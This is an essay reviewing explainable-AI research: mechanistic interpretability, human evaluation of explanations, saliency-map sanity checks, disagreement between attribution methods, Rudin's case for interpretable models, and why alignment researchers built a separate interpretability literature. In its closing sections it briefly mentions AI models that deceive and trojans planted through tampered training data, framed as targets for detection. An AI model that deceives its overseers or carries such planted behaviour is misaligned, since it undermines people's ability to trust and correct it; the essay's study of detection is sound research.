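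Neither example comes close to explaining a whole system. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, roughly 1 percent of the 5 to 6 million that Rabiza gives for InceptionV1. Anthropic's language model had one layer, while GPT-3 has 96. Rabiza acknowledges that mechanistic analysis may in practice be limited to small subsystems, because the parts of a large network may depend on one another too heavily to study separately.

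Like other XAI researchers, mechanistic researchers have explained models piece by piece. Their pieces fit together better, since a circuit shows how one component feeds another. Kästner and Crook answer worries about the size of networks by noting that patterns recur within a network and that an explanation can be useful without covering every parameter. That seems right, but it weakens the contrast they draw with the rest of XAI, where researchers also accept partial explanations that are good enough for a purpose.

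### Older work on internals

Another reply to the philosophers is that researchers studied internals throughout this period. Räuker and colleagues describe three well-established approaches:

- Feature visualization creates an input that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. If the result looks like a dog's face, the neuron may detect dogs. One study found, however, that natural images that strongly activate a neuron can be more useful for predicting its behaviour than artificial ones.
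- Network dissection uses images in which people have labelled objects, textures and other concepts. It compares the area where a neuron is active with the area that a concept covers, and divides the overlap by the combined area. If a neuron is active on 60 pixels, a dog covers 80 and they share 40, the score is 40 / (60 + 80 − 40) = 0.40.
- Probing can show that a network's internal activity contains some information. It doesn't show that the network uses it, and a failed probe may only mean that the probe was too simple.

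Kästner and Crook cite some of this work. They argue that mechanistic interpretability differs from other approaches in how researchers combine methods, not in which methods they use. The OpenAI team, for example, relied on feature visualization as one step in a longer investigation. On this view, separate studies visualizing some neurons wouldn't amount to mechanistic research, however many there were.

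XAI researchers had methods for describing single neurons and representations, but those methods didn't establish how the parts produce an output. The history therefore supports criticizing the field for that gap, but not for ignoring internals altogether. Kästner and Crook wrote in 2024 that academic attention to mechanistic research was still limited. That is hard to reconcile with Calderon and Reichart's finding that about one in nine NLP papers did mechanistic research, unless most of those papers also studied components in isolation.

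### Who needs to see inside a model

Many people who want an explanation have no use for a description of a model's circuits. A list of attention heads, for example, would not tell a refused loan applicant how to qualify. Calderon and Reichart argue that patients, doctors and customers mostly need to know the reasons for a single decision, and that regulators may prefer tests that work on any model. Developers have more use for details of a model's internals because they can change them.

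Kästner and Crook credit LIME with helping people choose between rival classifiers, and they value methods that show what would have changed a decision. They see mechanistic research as a complement to these tools, but suggest it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high, because it takes much more time, money and expertise.

Rabiza hopes that mechanistic findings can eventually serve wider audiences, with detailed accounts for developers and simpler ones for users. He admits that understanding such explanations probably requires some technical knowledge and calls for studies of how different groups interpret them.

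Calderon and Reichart infer that people who don't develop models care less about internals, but they counted published papers and didn't ask anyone what they needed. They also suggest that researchers in other fields choose LIME and SHAP because the software is familiar and easy to use, and either explanation would produce the same counts. Neuroscience is an exception, since 64 percent of the neuroscience papers they counted used probing, mostly to compare a model's internal activity with that of the brain. This suggests that at least some researchers outside NLP will study a model's internals when doing so answers a question they already have.

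## Testing explanations: what the reviews asked for and what researchers did

The most direct way to test whether an explanation helps people is to see what they can do with it. In 2017, two papers that later became very influential in the field urged researchers to run such tests and to learn from social scientists who already had. Other researchers have since counted which evaluation methods XAI papers use, so we can compare what the two papers asked for with what researchers did.

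### Two requests from 2017

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought researchers were judging interpretability largely by instinct. They proposed three classes of test:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on its intended users in a real task. For software that gives homework hints, researchers would measure whether students do better on a later test.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that laypeople can do. Participants might see an explanation and an input, then try to predict the model's output.
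- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants. Researchers use a formal measure as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions.

In the lending example, a bank could check whether loan officers catch more of the network's mistakes when they see its LIME scores. It could also ask laypeople to predict the network's decision on a new application, or count the features in each explanation. Counting features takes a programmer a few minutes, while an experiment with loan officers could take months.

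Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommended using proxies mainly after experiments with people had validated the type of model or the measure. They accepted that proxies could also be appropriate when a method was immature or when experiments with people would be unethical. They also imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell recorded how well the method performed on the task. Patterns in the table might predict which method would suit a new task, but they acknowledged that filling each cell would require an expensive experiment.

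Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew four findings from them:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
- They expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and their biases affect which ones they choose.
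- They usually find causes more satisfying than probabilities.
- Explaining is social, so it depends on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes.

A refused loan applicant probably wants to know why the bank didn't approve her. A ranked list of features shows how much each feature influenced the decision, which is slightly different information. Miller asked researchers to design explanations differently, and it is harder to count how many did so than to count experiments.

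### How many papers tested explanations on people

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced an explanation method. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable. Fifty-eight percent measured the quality of their explanations, and 22 percent reported a user study. Only 23 percent of the user studies, or about 16, involved experts in the relevant field.

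The share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20 percent from 2016 to 2020, so it didn't noticeably rise after the two requests. Purely anecdotal evaluation became less common and quantitative evaluation slightly more common.

Many of the quantitative tests were narrow. Nauta and colleagues listed twelve properties of a good explanation, and most papers that measured any of them measured only one or two. One of the most popular was coherence, or agreement with what people already know or believe. A coherence test can reward an explanation that is plausible but wrong. If a bank's neural network relied on something absurd, an accurate explanation of it would score badly.

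In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure from a much larger search. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus, then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253. After reading these, they excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original set, had tested explanations on people.

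This is almost certainly an undercount. The search phrases didn't include "user study", a very common name for such a test, and some authors describe their experiments only in the body of a paper. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 percent. But the figure from Nauta and colleagues is about 30 times as high as theirs. Differences between the samples must explain some of that gap, since Nauta and colleagues looked only at new methods presented at leading conferences.

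Several of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Some researchers just asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

More recently, in *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) studied 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 questions about each paper, and agreed with 88 percent of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Eleven percent of the papers included a user study, and 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation accurately reflects the model.

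| Study | Papers | Years | Share with tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a keyword search | About a decade | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences | 2023–2024 | 11% |

The samples differ too much to show that user studies became rarer, but nothing in them suggests that user studies became more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more frequent at human-computer interaction conferences, which their count left out. Some of the work that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted may therefore exist in that field.

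### Citation without compliance

Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper is among the most cited in XAI, but most researchers who present a new method still don't follow the most demanding part of its advice, which is to test the method on people.

Suh and colleagues provide a small check on whether authors who cite such advice also follow it. Eleven of their 253 papers cited an earlier paper by Miller and two colleagues, who had examined 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found no tests on people. Six of the eleven (55 percent) included such a test, compared with 54 percent of all the relevant papers. However, eleven papers is a tiny sample, and the search had already selected for papers that mentioned human testing, which authors who had read Miller's paper may have been more likely to do.

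The requests could still have had some effect. XAI grew quickly, so a constant share of papers with user studies means many more such studies each year. Without the requests, that share might have fallen.

The vocabulary spread much more easily. In 2018, *Explaining Explanations* described the three classes as the main contribution of Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses them to discuss evaluation in language processing, but reports that researchers in that field rarely do application-grounded evaluation. It also uses "functionally grounded" for measures of whether an explanation reflects the model, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term for substitutes for asking whether people understood the explanation. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because a short formula may be easy to understand and still misrepresent a network.

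Researchers took up Miller's findings in a similar way. Nauta and colleagues cite him for contrastivity, one of their twelve properties, but it wasn't among the five that researchers measured most often. Some researchers do use his account to plan experiments. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), for example, uses it because art historians also reach interpretations through dialogue.

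### Maps that ignored the model

Researchers found two serious problems with popular methods by comparing the explanations they produced. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on the model it supposedly explains. Kim co-wrote the paper, although its tests need no human participants.

The idea is easiest to see in a model with two inputs:

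f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A gradient explanation measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, so here it returns the weights w₁ and w₂. Replacing the weights with random numbers therefore changes the explanation. If a saliency map stays the same when a network's weights are randomized, it can't be describing what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests on image classifiers:

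1. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down, and compared the new maps with the original.
2. They shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a second network on the result. It memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels but could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

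Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using the network.

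Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A person could still make out a bird in the map after the team randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. Someone judging the method by eye would probably have missed the change in scores.

Readers can't detect the problem from the standard categories, because guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM fall into the same ones. Adebayo and colleagues credit the idea of shuffling labels to Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that networks can memorise random labels.

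In a later review, Nauta and colleagues listed both tests but cited only five papers that had used the weight test, compared with 31 that had added or removed features one at a time. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives randomisation tests their own section. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image model as a routine check.

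*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the checks depend on the images and the task, so a pass or a fail may mean less than it first seemed to. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the check. In an image with a single object, a map that highlights the object may look right even if the network has learned nothing.

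### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen conflicting explanations. They mostly compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

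Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. The simplest is:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Suppose LIME's top three features for the loan applicant are, in order, her risk estimate, her short credit file and her number of accounts. SHAP's are her risk estimate, her number of accounts and her recent credit checks. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only the features that are in the same position in both lists. Only the risk estimate is, so rank agreement is 0.33.

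They compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and images. For news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 across their top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored the same large regions, while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

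Some of the higher scores are less impressive than they look. The data on defendants have seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three, and feature agreement can't fall below 0.6.

The team also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. In 86 percent of responses about resolving disagreements, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The taxonomies couldn't have helped them choose between two conflicting explanations.

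*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Data scientists would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Position* treats the disagreement as unresolved and adds that tests of faithfulness conflict too. Tests that randomise weights, change inputs or retrain the model measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

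### Rudin's alternative

Someone who distrusts these explanations could avoid models that need them, as Rudin recommended in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She thought reviewers were leading the field in the wrong direction. As far as she knew, every recent review or commentary implied that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She criticised a DARPA diagram of this trade-off for having no data behind it and no units on its axes.

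She argued that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by using interpretable models to find and correct problems in the data.

Rudin also argued that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation can also match a model's predictions without reflecting how the model makes them. COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in the US justice system, estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a formula that included race and accused the tool of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these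 data, so the formula could have approximated COMPAS even if COMPAS never used race directly.

COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter 1 percent of them incorrectly, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate.

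Finding such a model can be difficult. One approach is to look for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible models to try them all, but Rudin's team ruled out most of them mathematically and found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

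Cynthia Rudin suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which she co-wrote, the ban puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box.

### The defence of post hoc methods

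Defenders of post hoc methods often accept that explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares these explanations to scientific models, which contain deliberate distortions, and tries to distinguish acceptable idealisation from deception.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and people rely on them anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they had saliency maps. In other experiments they cite, explanations increased people's tendency to defer to the AI or made the team perform worse. The benefit probably depends heavily on the task and the people doing it.

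This defence is weaker when those giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant may. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that the ambiguity of such explanations cannot be resolved, even in principle. The bank could then choose whichever explanation suited it. The researchers expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no studies that had tested this.

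Evidence is mixed on whether opaque models are more accurate than interpretable ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, though by a limited margin. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The policy study supports Rudin on accuracy but also found that interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability.

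*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures how well one can predict outcomes from the explanations alone. It uses AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, an interpretable additive model 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP's explanations 0.895. The paper argues that these results support using an accurate black box with explanations. Rudin's supporters could reply that the additive model scores only 0.017 lower than the black box and needs no approximate explanation. The importance of that difference depends on the consequences of the extra mistakes.

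Rudin's paper is one of the most cited in the field, but there is little evidence that it shifted the balance of research. In 2025, Hatherley and colleagues still described post hoc methods as the most popular approach. In the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues studied, the most common topics were concept-based explanations (31 percent), mechanistic interpretability (19 percent) and feature attribution (18 percent). But they focused mainly on post hoc methods, so their figures can't rule out growth in research on inherently interpretable models.

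In their paper, Moshkovitz, Rudin and their co-authors prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models. This is compatible with Rudin's earlier argument, which was strongest for structured data such as credit records, but it means that her advice offers no ready replacement for many of the models that researchers now study.

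### Do explanations affect anyone's work?

Moshkovitz and colleagues complain more broadly that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows". They apply this to everything from feature attributions to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They blame researchers for developing methods before deciding what the explanations are for. They direct their criticism mainly at methods meant to help users, and much less at research on model internals that seeks scientific understanding.

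One survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while only 29 percent mentioned rigorous research behind it. Fifteen didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and only four had run a user study.

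Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations rarely influence work. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. These cautions are reasonable, but they also make the survey weak evidence for the complaint. It supports the narrower claim that people often use explanations without knowing whether they are good.

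The paper's evidence on sparse autoencoders comes from other studies, which found them worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. Steering is an important use, but these results don't show whether sparse autoencoders help with others, such as finding errors.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think earlier calls for better testing failed because researchers didn't connect their measures to anything people needed to do, not because they hadn't heard the advice. *Position* recommends checking each automatic measure against people's performance on a specific task before relying on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim set much the same condition for proxies nine years earlier.

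## How alignment researchers came to build a separate interpretability literature

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from saliency maps. He first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles he and his colleagues at OpenAI began in March 2020. He had previously worked at Google Brain, where many colleagues distrusted saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote him recalling that a senior colleague there told him "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such skeptics to reconsider the subject.

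The distrust was reasonable, since researchers were finding around then that some saliency maps hardly depended on the model they were supposed to explain. Most machine learning researchers took interpretability to mean saliency, because it was the dominant interpretability method in computer vision and computer vision dominated machine learning. In the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Tracing an algorithm through a network's weights was a new aim for people who worked on images.

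### From images to language

In 2021, members of the Circuits team who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models. They compared reverse engineering a model to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

By then, NLP researchers had been studying the insides of language models for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe match many mechanistic methods with earlier NLP work, and find that the same objections often apply to both:

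| Earlier NLP work | Later mechanistic work | Shared objection |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and comparing word vectors | Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity | The geometry may have little to do with what the model does |
| Attention maps | Attention patterns as evidence of what a head does | Attention may not show what the model relied on |
| Probing | The logit lens, which reads a prediction from a middle layer | A model may contain information without using it |
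| Matching single neurons to sentiment or syntax | Circuits of neurons and attention heads | One neuron may respond to several unrelated things |

NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, and the Anthropic team's work on induction heads added an explanation of how two heads act together. But Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the mechanistic work on language as a direct continuation of the older field. Both have published in that field and cite their own papers as part of it, so they may be quick to see precedents, although Olah gave them feedback. Neel Nanda, who started Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has since told 80,000 Hours that he is "a big convert to probes", a technique that NLP researchers were using in 2016.

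The NLP and mechanistic researchers differed more in their reasons for doing the work. NLP researchers had mostly wanted to know what linguistic structure a model had learned. AI safety was mainly the mechanistic researchers' goal, although Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as uniting both groups. Many mechanistic researchers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Hase and Shen list four benefits that Olah expected in 2019. Developers could check a model for problems before releasing it, design better models, and correct mistakes during training. They might also build "microscope AI", a system that people would study for what it had learned instead of letting it act in the world.

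### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found researchers using the word in four ways:

- The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. It requires evidence about cause and effect, and about what happens between input and output.
- The broad technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activity.
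- The narrow cultural meaning covers whatever the mechanistic community produces.
- The broad cultural meaning covers all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

The difference between the technical and cultural meanings of "mechanistic" is clearest with ROME, a 2022 method for editing facts stored in a language model. Its inventors located the facts with activation patching, which involves running the model on two texts, copying one component's activity from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. If it does, the component plays a causal role. There is therefore a strong case for calling ROME mechanistic in both technical senses.

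In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but classified ROME itself as non-mechanistic. He may have had in mind that editing a fact is arguably a different goal from explaining a computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace activation patching to two papers from 2020, one of them published at BlackboxNLP, a workshop run by the NLP community.

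Applying the four definitions to some familiar research gives:

| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ROME | Yes | Yes | No, by Nanda's classification | Yes |
| Early NLP probing studies | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| LIME | No | No | No | Yes |

The meaning of "mechanistic" gradually broadened. The original comparison with reverse engineering didn't specify which methods were acceptable, so researchers came to apply the word to any inspection of a model's internals. After the mechanistic community began working on language, its methods no longer distinguished it from NLP researchers, and Nanda wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suggested in 2024 that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors'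 social network". Mechanistic researchers have even returned to gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to leave behind.

Some researchers propose a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they don't explain how a model recognises that a text contains a repeating pattern. The definition is unlikely to be widely adopted, since it excludes the community's best-known result.

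Many NLP researchers now call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this is partly because students ask to work on the subject and funders pay for it. Alignment researchers also collaborate with people outside their community. David Bau, one of ROME's inventors, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

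### What kept the groups apart

Many NLP researchers didn't know about the mechanistic community, which published mainly on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

Some members of the alignment community also worried that publishing would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Someone who understands how a network works may see how to improve it, and Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation for two papers on more capable models, according to their authors. The 2023 forum post that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite for this view is more moderate than their description of it. It recommends showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk ones widely. It also lists benefits of publishing, such as feedback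 and attracting new researchers, and describes mechanistic work as unusually well suited to academic venues.

In a response included in the post, Nanda told newcomers that they worried far too much about helping AI developers. That fear can explain only part of the separation, because anyone could read the public forums. A better explanation may be that forum posts reached the readers these researchers cared about most. The post says that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum probably have the highest proportion of readers who care about alignment of any public venues. It also warns that academics usually don't count blog posts as research, however good they are.

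Training programmes brought in people with no ties to NLP. After 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) became a main route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. A fifth of the projects in its summer 2023 cohort were on mechanistic interpretability, according to Azizi Search's *Mechanistic interpretability*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. At some elite universities, student societies discussed existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over free meals.

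Much of the money came from funders concerned about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) offered up to $1 million over two years. Olah (2021) wrote its interpretability prompt, *Interpretability*, which asked for progress towards reverse engineering networks so that auditors could catch unanticipated safety problems. *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, a response to the prompt, describes the Circuits thread as probably the best example, but notes that researchers deeply understood very little beyond low-level vision.

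NLP researchers could apply, since the call was open to academics, but they would have had to present their work as a contribution to alignment. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* announces a $737,000 grant, partly for course materials on mechanistic interpretability, to a group led by Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the BlackboxNLP paper on activation patching. Such funding could therefore bring the groups together as well as keep them apart. Funders still tie this funding to safety. In *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences offers between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

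When mechanistic interpretability researchers started submitting to academic conferences, they preferred general machine learning venues and their own workshops. ACL's restrictions on preprints, since lifted, had discouraged some of them. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, publicly invited them to submit to ACL venues, and the 2023 workshop held a panel on the divide between mechanistic and NLP researchers. Nanda conceded there that his community's efforts to engage with academia hadn't extended to specialised NLP venues.

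Newcomers probably picked up the separation mostly from reading lists. Popular mechanistic tutorials and guides often begin their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. Nanda meant his glossary to be a canonical source for a field whose ideas were scattered across many papers. A student who started with such a guide could learn about induction heads in detail without hearing of the NLP work from 2016 to 2020.

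### Casper's charge of renaming

By 2023, NLP researchers were complaining on social media that alignment researchers overlooked earlier work. Belinkov wrote that one safety paper "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years, and Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

In 2023, Stephen Casper made a longer version of the complaint from inside the safety community. He posts on the Alignment Forum as scasper and had co-written, with Räuker and colleagues, the survey of research on model internals. He argued that safety researchers were cut off from other interpretability research and kept "reinventing, renaming, and repeating" it. He had often heard experienced researchers advise juniors to start projects without spending much time reading. Some of them, a little dismissively, called everything outside their own approach "traditional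 interpretability".

Casper supported the charge by counting the 21 subsections on methods in his survey. Only one was about circuits. Work by the safety community made up a significant part of only four, and the other 17, or 81 percent, described research mostly from elsewhere.

The count shows that safety researchers had plenty to read, but not whether they had read it. It also counts headings rather than papers, and Casper and his co-authors chose the headings. If they had divided circuits into three subsections, the safety community would have looked more important even though its research was the same. Casper was clearly trying to steer researchers by using a survey's taxonomy to tell them what they had neglected.

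Casper gave several examples of duplicated effort. To explain a circuit, a researcher has to guess what program the network is running, and computer scientists have long studied how to generate programs automatically, which they call program synthesis. This is very hard for large programs, so Casper expected that people would never explain a large network by hand. He also considered detecting deception almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, harmful behaviours that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data.

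### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's most detailed example is about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Mechanistic interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic and often explain them by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: dogs, cars and trees. It can assign each one a pair of activity levels, which we can draw as arrows 120 degrees apart:

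dog = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the current activity by that feature's numbers and adds the results. If the image contains only a dog, the dog scores 1 and the other two features score −0.5, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. If a dog and a car appear together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the dog and car each score only about 0.5. So superposition works best when features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first one reacts to all three features and the second to both cars and trees.

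Other machine learning researchers had been studying entanglement since at least 2012. In an entangled representation, each neuron mixes several of the underlying factors in the data, such as an object's size and colour. For example:

neuron 1 = size + colour

neuron 2 = size − colour

Neither neuron represents a single factor, but someone could recover the size by averaging the two. In the first example, recombining the two neurons can't give each of the three features its own neuron, because there are too few. Superposition is therefore a more specific idea than entanglement, which can occur even when there are enough neurons for every factor.

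This difference weakens Casper's case a little, but two of the earlier works he found, by Thorpe and by Arora and colleagues, come closer to superposition itself. In order of date, the research he discusses includes:

- 1989: Thorpe studied how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and called this "distributed coding".
- 2012: Bengio and colleagues described entangled representations.
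- 2016: Arora and colleagues studied words with several meanings, and described the vectors for these words as being in "superposition".
- 2017: Olah and colleagues described neurons that seem to detect several unrelated features.
- 2020: Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic" and attributed them to "superposition".

Olah's team knew about the research on entanglement but cited none of it in their 2020 article. They wrote that the research studied essentially the same problem as theirs and tended to focus on known features in generative models. Casper accepted that most of this research was about autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct data, but he didn't think this made it irrelevant. He also acknowledged that a 2022 Anthropic article discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

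He was less satisfied with another Anthropic article from that year, which introduced a way to make neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had already used a form of this competition.

Casper was right about the overlap, though "renaming" describes polysemanticity better than superposition. The main problem is that people who search for one set of terms won't find research that uses the other. Casper said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him, even though he knew both literatures unusually well.

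### The case for reinventing

Several commenters on Casper's post agreed with him. One saw the same insularity in alignment research on learning human values. Another was new to interpretability and had just spent a week skimming the wider XAI literature.

Others thought he had gone too far. One commenter accepted that explaining circuits might resemble program synthesis but didn't think that made it a reinvention. The same commenter defended work on toy problems, which has often led to theories that help with real ones. Another doubted that methods for finding trojans would work for deception, because whether a model is being deceptive depends on its reasoning, which may not produce obviously different behaviour.

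The most direct opponent voted against the post because they believed reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable. They thought Casper had attacked a weak version of that view. Casper asked for a stronger version and accepted that reframing can be productive, but he saw no benefit from it in this case. He thought research on disentanglement had produced useful methods for building interpretable models, while the safety community had not.

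Subsequent work gives his opponent some support. Later in 2023, Anthropic researchers trying to solve polysemanticity used sparse autoencoders to separate the features in a language model, so the new framing did lead to a method that many others took up. But Saphra and Wiegreffe note that NLP researchers had been interested in sparse encodings since at least 2018. Starting from the older literature might have produced the same method sooner or shown its limits earlier, though there is no way to test this.

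### Did XAI surveys play a part?

In explaining the term, Olah blamed the reputation of saliency maps and mentioned no surveys. Casper's criticism concerns earlier research in general, and he didn't blame survey taxonomies either. The separation from NLP researchers is even harder to attribute to XAI surveys, because NLP researchers could read the same surveys and studied model internals anyway.

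Some alignment researchers read XAI reviews and recommended them to others. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview posted on the Alignment Forum in 2020, is organized around Lipton's categories and calls his paper the best for understanding the different definitions of interpretability. For specific techniques, it recommends the survey by Guidotti and colleagues. Hase and Shen, who summarized 70 papers for alignment readers in 2021, assumed those readers already knew the ideas in Lipton's paper and in Doshi-Velez and Kim's. They also chose Miller's survey as their highlight on theory.

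People acted on at least some of this advice. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* announced a discussion of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the 2021 review that Rudin co-wrote, and another announcement, *Alignment Reading Group*, was for a meeting on the 2020 overview. So the early alignment community didn't ignore XAI reviews. Casper's impression that safety researchers read too little may better describe the years after 2021, when newcomers could start from mechanistic guides.

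The 2020 overview also contains the best evidence that XAI categories suited this work badly. It follows the standard scheme and discusses Olah's articles together with saliency maps, under "Visualization/Local Explanations", even though Olah was trying to distinguish his work from saliency. This could have given him another reason to want a separate name, but he never mentioned it.

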